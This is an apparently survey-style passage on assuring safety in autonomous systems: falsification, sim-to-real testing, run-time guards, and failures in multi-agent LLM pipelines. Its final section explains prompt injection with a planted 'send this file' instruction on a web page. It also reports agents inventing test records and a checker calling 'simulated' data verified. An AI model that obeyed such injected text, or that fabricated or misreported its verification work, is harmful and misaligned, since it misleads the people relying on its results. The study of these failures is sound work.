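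Pacti's results are sound but often stricter than necessary. In tests on nontrivial random problems, the conditions it derived for meeting a requirement were exact in only 35% of cases. Running time can also rise quickly with the number of internal variables that Pacti must remove from the final contract. On one family of problems with true-or-false variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes.

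## Testing the whole system in simulation

A proof from contracts assumes that the engineers have considered all the relevant interactions and environments (premise 4), so it cannot reveal any that they missed. Running the assembled system sometimes reveals them, because the actual software has to respond to whatever happens. Engineers run most of these tests in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody.

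Tests on recorded data miss the effects of a closed loop, in which a system's actions change what it encounters next. An easy way to test a driving system is to compare the path it plans with the path a human driver took in a recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested both on recordings and in a simulator, where the car follows its own plans and other traffic reacts. Among seven systems, closeness to the human path hardly predicted the simulated driving score, and the system with the closest paths had the second-worst score.

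A newer score for recordings, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, matched the simulated score much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But the system that scored best for safety on recordings came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which barely lowers the score on a four-second recording but leads to penalties for slowness over a whole route.

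### The cost of showing that failures are rare

The first section showed that 299 random runs without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. For n runs, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7.

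In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would therefore take 300 million miles without a death, or about 470 million miles with one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives a well-known estimate of this kind. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) still puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

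Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died during those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep updating their software.

A simulated run costs less than a physical one. To show that a 30-second scenario goes wrong less than once in a million runs, engineers need three million runs without a failure, or 25,000 hours of simulated time. A thousand computers running the simulation in real time could finish in about a day.

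### Searching for failures

Most runs in random sampling test situations that a good system handles easily. Falsification, the automated search for a violation, instead uses the result of each run to choose the next.

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing. Suppose a car must always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. It passes whether its closest approach is 20 metres or 5.1 metres, but the second run nearly failed. Engineers therefore calculate a score called *robustness*, which here is the smallest value of the distance minus 5 during the run. These two runs score 15 and 0.1. A run with a closest approach of 3 metres scores −2, and a negative score means the run violated the requirement. For more complicated requirements, the score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, the score for "always" is the lowest over time, and the score for "eventually"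 is the highest over time.

A scenario generator turns a few numbers, such as the car's speed and the time of day, into a complete simulation. An optimiser varies these numbers to lower the score. In *cross-entropy sampling*, for example, the optimiser draws a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores and makes similar ones more likely in the next batch.

Cameras make the search harder because a single image contains far too many numbers to vary one by one. The score may also not show how close the system is to failing. As long as the network recognises the vehicle ahead, the car brakes in good time, and the score is the same even if a slightly darker image would have made the network miss the vehicle.

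### A perfect detector and a useless one

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid this problem by searching the car's behaviour and the network's images separately. In their simulated emergency brake, a radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, a camera and a neural network look for a vehicle and warn the braking system if they find one. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and it must not hit it. The search has five steps:

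1. Replace the network with a perfect detector and simulate many combinations of speed and distance. Any collisions are failures that a better network would not prevent.
2. Replace the network with a detector that is always wrong, and repeat the simulations.
3. Keep the combinations that were safe in step 1 but not in step 2. These form the *region of uncertainty*, where the detector's answer can decide the outcome.
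4. Search for images that the real network gets wrong at the distances in this region. This step does not require simulating the car.
5. Run the complete system with those images.

Steps 1 and 2 involve only two numbers, speed and distance. For step 4, the researchers used a single desert road and varied the other car's position across the road, its distance and the image's brightness. They tested AlexNet, a well-known image network, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and found that it tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

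One of the resulting tests started at 27 mph, 45 metres from a car in the middle of a dim road. The network did not recognise the car, and the complete system hit it. When the researchers moved the car sideways to a position where the network recognised it, the system stopped in time.

Other mistakes were harmless. At 25 mph, failing to detect the car led to a collision when it was 40 metres away but not when it was 45 metres away. A second network, Inception-v3, failed to detect a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar covers that range.

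A detector that makes inconsistent mistakes can be worse than one that is always wrong in the same way. In Tempe, the software failed when the woman's label kept changing, and a detector that made the same mistake throughout would not have triggered that fault. A search limited to the region of uncertainty could miss such failures. Any failure it does report is real, at least for the simulated system, because step 5 runs the complete system. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could also support proofs of safety, where missed failures would matter more.

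### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet together with its controller in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they did not know which conditions the images might have missed. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds.

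Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a much stricter limit than the 8 metres in the Markov chain. Many runs started up to 8 metres from the line, so the testers weakened the requirement to give the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. The aircraft met this weaker requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

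To find out why, the testers plotted the robustness score against each condition. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

A third pattern, which was harder to explain, was that results rose and fell irregularly on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. The shadow in the image depends on the aircraft's shape, the camera's position on the wing, the sun and the clouds, so an engineer considering only one of these could easily overlook it.

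The testers then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, and reran the failed simulations. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

The testers trained three new networks, each on as many images as the original.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
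| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the crossing but worse than the other two new ones along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the testers further trained the network trained on random conditions, using 20% more images. The whole system's success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images also showed random conditions, but fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing, where the system was already known to fail.

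The table may overstate the improvements, because the first two new training sets came from the same scenario generator as the test runs. Fremont and colleagues also point out that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

### When a search finds nothing

The 55.2% figure came from random sampling, so it estimates a rate, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That rate applies to the generator's mix of conditions, in which the aircraft often starts far from the line and up to 30 degrees off course, so it does not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in ordinary taxiing.

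Runs from a targeted search do not give a direct estimate of the failure rate. The testers also applied cross-entropy sampling to the first retrained network. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler was drawing 79% of starting points from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, and nearly all the others from the 200 metres before that stretch or the first 200 metres of the runway. Only about 1% of the runs started in the remaining 1,400 metres, which make up 70% of the length tested. If engineers repaired the network and another 1,000 runs from this sampler all passed, they would have good evidence about the crossing, but only about ten of those runs would have started in the remaining 1,400 metres.

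Engineers can correct for uneven sampling by weighting the results. The stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres is 10% of the runway but received 79% of the runs, so each failure there should count as about an eighth of a failure. The same correction gives each of the ten runs elsewhere a weight of about 70, so a single failure among them would change the estimate greatly.

Both methods test only situations that the generator can produce. The testers found the problem at the crossing because they let the aircraft start anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway. If they had started it only in the first 1,000 metres, they would not have found the problem however many runs they did. Their generator also had no setting for other vehicles, so the results don't show how the system would respond to a truck crossing the runway.

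### From the simulator to the road

When a simulator differs from the real world, a system may pass in simulation but fail in reality, or fail in simulation but pass in reality. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first problem *false confidence* and the second *false alarms*.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured both with a small self-driving car on indoor tracks. They compared real drives with three kinds of test: a full simulation, the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and the real car receiving real sensor data with simulated objects added. One driving system had separate parts for obstacle detection (using a depth sensor), planning and control. The other was a single network that turned camera images into steering commands. The table shows how many runs failed.

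| System and track | Real drives | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On an easy track, both systems passed every run in all four kinds of test. The samples are small. If real and fully simulated drives had the same failure rate, a difference as large as the one in the first row would occur about 8% of the time, the one in the second row less than 1%, and the one in the third row about 10%.

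For the system with separate parts, the researchers could trace the real failures to errors in detecting obstacles, which did not occur with the simulator's clean sensor data. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight runs succeeded both in reality and in simulation. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one (its left turns were 45% too tight in a separate test), but this did not change any result once the planner had the true positions.

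A large measured difference between simulation and reality may be harmless, while a small one near a braking threshold can turn a pass into a fail. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 propose ways to reduce this gap. Only 61 measure more than one of the gap's four main aspects: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. The survey recommends running the same tests in simulation and in reality, and reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

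### Simulators that are themselves learned

Programmers build a conventional simulator from models of roads, vehicles and sensors. In a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings generates what the sensors would detect next. Waymo announced one in February 2026, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and laser data, and can depict events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. The announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

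Other developers have published comparisons between simulation and reality. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a driving system on real camera images and on a learned simulator's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of images. This is good evidence about scenes that a real car recorded, but once a simulated car leaves the recorded path, there are no real images to compare.

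Learned simulators seem better at ranking systems than at measuring how often they fail. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the carmaker's driving software in a learned simulator and in real vehicles. The two kinds of test ranked the versions in the same order for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for four versions of a robot controller, from barely trained to fully trained. Their success rates were 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4% in simulation, and 0%, 63.0%, 79.7% and 87.1% in separate real trials. A developer could use the simulator to choose the best version, but not to determine its real success rate.

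In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), researchers replaced one sensor simulator with another and kept the traffic, physics and starting conditions the same. This isolates the effect of the images on the driving, but it does not establish how realistic either simulator is, because two simulators that agree can share the same error.

### Combining real and simulated runs

Engineers can use a simulator that is wrong on average if its errors are consistent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, recreate each real drive in a simulator and also simulate many drives for which they have no real measurement. They then estimate the real average as

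real average − β × (simulated average for the paired drives − simulated average for the extra drives),

where β is larger when simulated and real results are more closely related. If the real drives happened to be unusually easy, their simulated versions will look easy too, and the second term corrects for this. A simulator that always adds 1 metre to a distance does no harm, because the extra metre cancels out.

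Luo and colleagues measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections in 138 real drives and simulated another 781. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a walking robot whose simulated and real errors were almost unrelated, the basic method gave practically no benefit. The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can hide rare, dangerous cases.

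Regulators and testing bodies also combine virtual and physical tests. According to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations body that develops vehicle regulations recommend comparing the two and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP also checks its virtual tests against physical ones, but its procedure permits idealised perception. Passing a test with idealised perception gives little evidence about errors like those that caused the small car's real failures.

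For rare failures, the number of physical tests still limits what simulation can establish. A system that fails in reality either fails in the matching simulation too or passes there, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated pass and real failure).

A system's real-world failure rate is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the rate at which it passes in simulation but fails in the real world. Three million simulated runs without a failure can bring the upper limit on the first rate down to one in a million, at 95% confidence. Without further assumptions, engineers can estimate the second rate only from scenarios they have run both in simulation and in the real world. If they run 300 randomly chosen scenarios both ways and find none that passes only in simulation, the upper limit on the second rate is still 1%.

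## Run-time guards and backup controllers

When testing cannot show that a component fails rarely enough, engineers can limit how its failures affect the system. A *run-time guard* checks the component's outputs while the system runs and blocks or replaces doubtful ones. If engineers can verify the guard, they can provide a guarantee for the whole system even though nobody has verified the component it checks.

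*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the final result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

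Sorting is an easy case because checking an answer is much simpler than finding one. No quick check can establish that a steering command is correct. Sha's method for control systems therefore checks only whether the system could still be saved after carrying out the command.

### Recoverable states

This arrangement is called the *Simplex architecture*. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simpler verified controller serves as a backup, and a verified switch determines which of the two is in control. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

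The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph. The car is still in an allowed state because it has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is *recoverable* if the backup, starting from there, would keep the system in allowed states from then on.

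At each step, the switch predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. It lets the command through if that state is recoverable and uses the backup's command otherwise. It follows by induction that a system that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. If the current state is recoverable, the next one is too, either because the switch has checked it or because the backup keeps the system in recoverable states.

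This proof does not depend on the high-performance controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. This removes one of the ways Premise 5 can fail. But the proof needs an accurate model of how the system moves and a correct reading of its current state. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup, and that the backup must always run on time.

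For a simple system, engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance. For a more complicated one, the guard can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts to derive a switching rule for each component separately, which avoids analysing the whole system at once.

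The backup controller does not need to be verified if the guard checks each manoeuvre before relying on it. When a new manoeuvre fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that this method is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In their simulations, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

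### A brake with a backup

Suppose the braking car from the first section approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) under an unverified controller. The backup is full braking, with the same 0.3-second delay, 8 m/s² deceleration and 1-metre margin as before. By the earlier stopping-distance calculation, a state with a true distance of d metres and a speed of v m/s is recoverable when

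d ≥ 1 + 0.3v + v²/16.

At 20 m/s, this distance is 32 metres. The switch has to act at a greater distance because it checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the controller may accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s², to 20.3 m/s. The distance reading is also 0.2 seconds old and may be 2 metres too high.

| What the distance must cover | Metres |
|---|---|
| Braking from 20.3 m/s | 25.8 |
| Delay before the brakes respond | 6.1 |
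| Margin at the end | 1.0 |
| Travel before the next check | 2.0 |
| Travel since the sensor took the reading | 4.0 |
| Error in the reading | 2.0 |
| Total | 40.9 |

The switch can therefore accept a command to accelerate only if the reading is at least 40.9 metres. Each additional tenth of a second of sensing delay adds 2 metres to this minimum.

### Shields

A *shield* replaces or rules out single actions and leaves every other choice to the original controller, whereas Simplex hands the whole car to another controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for programs that learn by trial and error, which can do harm while they are still learning. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it chooses.

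In the braking example, suppose the true distance is 34.5 metres, the speed is 20 m/s and the sensor is perfect. After 0.1 seconds of acceleration, the car would be 32.5 metres away and need 32.8 metres to be recoverable. If it held its speed, it would need only 32 metres. A shield would forbid accelerating but allow the car to hold its speed. A Simplex switch given a command to accelerate would brake fully.

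Like Simplex, a shield has to look ahead. A car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge, so Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse model of the surroundings to work out the states from which the system can no longer avoid an unsafe outcome. Some shields accept a small risk. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets engineers set a limit on that risk, such as 1% or 0.1%, and removes actions that exceed it from the learner's options.

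### Guards in flight

The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A guard called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a more gradual guard on the X-62, a modified F-16. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup, which makes a level 180-degree turn:

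command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable states. During five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The researchers counted all 14 tests as successes. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits, but it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the guard's model simplifies how the aircraft responds to commands. The formal guarantee applies only to this model, which also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

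Sharing control also made the aircraft bob up and down in the tests, as λ rose and fell when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. Taking more control from the pilot would have reduced this, but the researchers prioritized the pilot's authority. Even if the tests had been a random sample, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. A human flew every test, so the results are weaker evidence about an AI pilot, which might react differently when the guard overrides it.

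A guard can also warn the pilot instead of intervening. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate warnings for test pilots. The warnings must come early enough for the pilot to abort the manoeuvre, so the monitor has to predict violations further ahead than a guard that acts by itself.

### Guards on robots

A guard changes the situations that the guarded component encounters, which can undermine Premise 2. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found this with two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The guard changed each movement only as much as needed to avoid a collision.

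The table shows how often the robot completed the task in 20 runs. "Varied" training used demonstrations that followed different paths, and "avoidance" training used demonstrations that went around obstacles. All the training sets were the same size.

| Model and task | No guard, usual training | Guard, usual training | Guard, varied training | Guard, avoidance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
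| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every run without the guard included a collision, and none of the 240 runs with it did. But the guard often pushed the arm into positions that the usual demonstrations had not covered, and the π0.5 model then rarely finished the task. The guard was still needed after better training, because without it the retrained π0.5 models collided in 20% and 35% of runs on the sponge task.

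Guards for vehicles can leave a similar gap. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most check for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

The robot's guard also relies on a learned detector to find the obstacle, so it can't avoid an obstacle the detector misses. A braking switch has the same weakness, because it treats the road as clear when its sensor misses a vehicle. Simplex removes the need to verify the controller, but the guarantee still depends on accurate perception.

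### A guard for TaxiNet

Engineers can also put a guard on perception, but they can rarely prove that it works because nobody has a rule for which images a network will misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested such a guard on TaxiNet. They ran the network on 5,554 separate images and searched its internal values for patterns that always accompanied an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of these patterns appeared for 755 images. The guard rejects any new image that produces one of the more common patterns.

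It accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 test images, or 82.1%.

| Result | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position category | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading category | 69.99% | 76% |
| Right heading read as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Position slightly right of the line, read correctly | 65.8% | 62.8% |

The guard made many mistakes. It accepted 2,190 of the 3,333 images for which the network predicted the wrong heading category, and it rejected 1,983 images, including 840 for which the predicted category was right. For aircraft slightly right of the line, the network was less accurate on the accepted images than on all images.

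But the guard more than halved the share of right headings misread as left, the error that can turn an aircraft past its heading limit. With the new error rates, the earlier two-step calculation gives a 0.4% chance of passing that limit, down from 1.0%. This drop would be hard to predict from the improvement in average accuracy.

### Ten failures in a row

When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts or enters a safe mode. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, regardless of whether earlier images were rejected. Under this assumption, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million, so the system would almost never have to abort or enter the safe mode.

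Fog or glare can last much longer than ten images. If each rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row is 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%. Engineers would then have to plan for aborts as routine events. The assumed chance of rejection is also the same for every position and heading, although the guard rejected 21% of images with a straight heading and only 5% of those with a left heading.

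Retrying can weaken the guard too. Suppose the network misreads every foggy image and the guard rejects 80% of them. In ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one misread image gets through, and the system acts on the first one that does. The researchers' model also keeps the aircraft still during the retries, while a real aircraft would keep rolling.

To avoid endless retries, the rest of the system must be able to handle a missing estimate. Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned components report an "unknown" or degraded status. A taxiing aircraft could then slow down and alert an operator. But stopping is not safe for every machine. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that a robot may spill a hot drink if it brakes abruptly, or lose its balance if it freezes.

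### Failures that guards introduce

A guard that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the guard will intervene wrongly about once every 28 hours. If real emergencies occur once in 10,000 hours, the guard will make about 360 false interventions for each necessary one. Users may then switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected pilots to switch off Auto GCAS after a single false pull-up. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They considered an intervention acceptable only if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover.

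Waiting that long increases the risk of *late switching*. The braking car's recoverable states were calculated for a deceleration of 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², a car that starts to recover at 20 m/s, 32 metres from the vehicle, will hit it at about 12 m/s. Engineers could assume 5 m/s² everywhere, but the required distance would rise to 47 metres and the guard would intervene more often on dry roads.

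The two controllers can also alternate rapidly if the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed. This can wear out brakes and jolt passengers. A common remedy is to leave the backup in control until the car meets a separate condition, such as having stopped.

Several guards on one system can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If it avoids the ground first, it may cross the boundary. One combined guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more to develop. Uber avoided a conflict between two braking systems by switching off Volvo's, and so lost the protection that system gave.

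Finally, the guard or backup may depend on the *same faulty sensor* as the main controller, giving both a common cause of failure. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required it not to act when a system it depends on has failed. This prevents the wrong manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures. In the braking car, a switch that used radar could act when the camera missed a vehicle, unless the radar missed it too.

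## Systems built from language models

A run-time guard on an aircraft can check quantities such as altitude and speed. Many newer AI systems are built from language models that exchange text, which contains no such quantity to check. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) surveys these *compound AI systems*, which combine language models with other components. Common components are retrievers, which find relevant documents, and tools, such as a database or a program that runs code. An *agent* is a language model that chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The five premises also apply to these systems but are harder to establish.

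### What changes when the parts exchange text

A contract can limit a distance detector's error to 2 metres. Nobody has a similar limit for errors in an instruction or a summary, so a well-formed message can still leave out something essential. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol fix the format in which a model calls a tool, but they don't ensure that the content of the call is correct.

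TaxiNet's error profile covers 15 combinations of position and heading, but a language model's input can be any text, including text from an attacker. The model also receives instructions and data in the same form, so if an attacker puts the sentence "send this file to the following address" on a web page, an agent that reads the page may send the file. This attack is called *prompt injection*.

Engineers often use one model as planner, worker and checker, so the checker may share the worker's errors. The supplier may also replace that model, which can make a pipeline worse even if the new model is better. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises retesting any agent after a software update, including a new model version.

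Repeating a failed step is harder for a language model agent than for ordinary software. Such software gives each payment request a fixed identifier, so a bank can recognise a second attempt and ignore it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent writes its request anew each time, so the second attempt may not match the first.

Spera's theorem shows that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe when combined. People can also deliberately misuse a combination of models that developers have judged individually safe.

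### One task through four components

Suppose a company asks its AI system to delete the records of customers who left more than seven years ago, except those involved in a lawsuit. A planner divides the task, a retriever finds documentation, a coding agent writes a script and a checker approves it.

| Component | What it passes on | Test it passes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | An instruction to delete the records of customers who left more than seven years ago | Every step has a component assigned to it | The lawsuit exception is missing |
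| Retriever | A help page stating that current customers have no end date | The page is relevant to the query | The page is old, and renewed contracts now have an end date too |
| Coding agent | A script that deletes records with an end date over seven years ago | The script works on sample records | The agent invented the sample records to fit the help page |
| Checker | Its approval | The script matches the planner's instruction | The checker saw neither the original request nor the database |

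The script deletes evidence needed in court, along with the records of some current customers. The planner dropped a constraint, and every later component correctly did an easier task. The claim about end dates came from a sentence on an old page, and a script based on it was approved although no component had checked the claim against the database. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes such an error as gaining authority each time an agent relays it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real case in which the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

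Premise 1 fails here, as it did in Tempe, because the parts' requirements together do not imply the system requirement. Nobody required the checker to read the original request, and nobody required any component to test the help page's claim on real records.

### Studies of failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used classification of failures in systems where several agents work together. Its data set contains more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven such systems. Human experts developed the categories by reading runs and comparing their labels. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled runs automatically, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts.

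MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Problems of system design, such as disobeying the task's specification or repeating steps, make up 44.2% of the labelled failures. Another 32.3% are misalignments between agents, such as drifting away from the task or failing to ask for clarification. The other 23.5% are failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. Some systems had checkers that tested only superficial matters, such as whether code compiled. These percentages describe failures on benchmark tasks with models such as GPT-4o, so they do not show how often current products fail.

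Poor checking is still common in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones contained an incorrect verification. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Engineers cannot tell what to repair from a label such as "incorrect verification". Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 44 runs with this label, the original errors were wrong decisions, invented facts, garbled hand-offs, misread observations and faulty task descriptions. In ten runs, all from one system, the error was in the hand-off at the start, mostly because a manager agent had given its team a garbled or different task.

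The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One checker noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

No agent's response fully removed an error in any of the 95 runs. This partly reflects how the researchers chose the runs, since a run in which an agent fixed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) included successful runs. It found local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves in 54.3% of 258 successful runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones. Of the 225 such errors in successful runs, 51 went uncorrected into later steps, and a test that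 scores only final answers would miss them because those answers were still right.

Huang and colleagues replayed failed runs from the point of an error, once with the error corrected and once unchanged. In one system, 47.2% of the runs succeeded with the correction, compared with 1.0% without it. In another, 49.4% succeeded with the correction, but 42.1% succeeded without it. Without the unchanged replays, the researchers would have attributed chance successes to the correction.

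Labels for which agent or step caused a failure are uncertain. Three people who independently analysed failed runs for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) agreed moderately well on the agent responsible (0.72 on a kappa-like scale) and less well on the step (0.64). In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four language-model judges all named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, and related models agreed much more often than unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues used Claude to label all their runs and report no human check of its labels, so their figures are best read as approximate.

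### Incidents in working systems

Benchmark runs miss many failures that occur in deployed products. Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incidents for *Compound AI System Reliability*, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted on-call engineers. They excluded outages at outside suppliers unless the system's design had made the effects worse.

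Two researchers labelled each incident independently, then merged their labels into 23 kinds of failure. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences, so their initial agreement was lower. Retrieval accounted for 25.3% of incidents, text generation for 20.7%, tools for 19.3%, coordination for 18.7%, and integration faults such as mismatched data formats for 16.0%.

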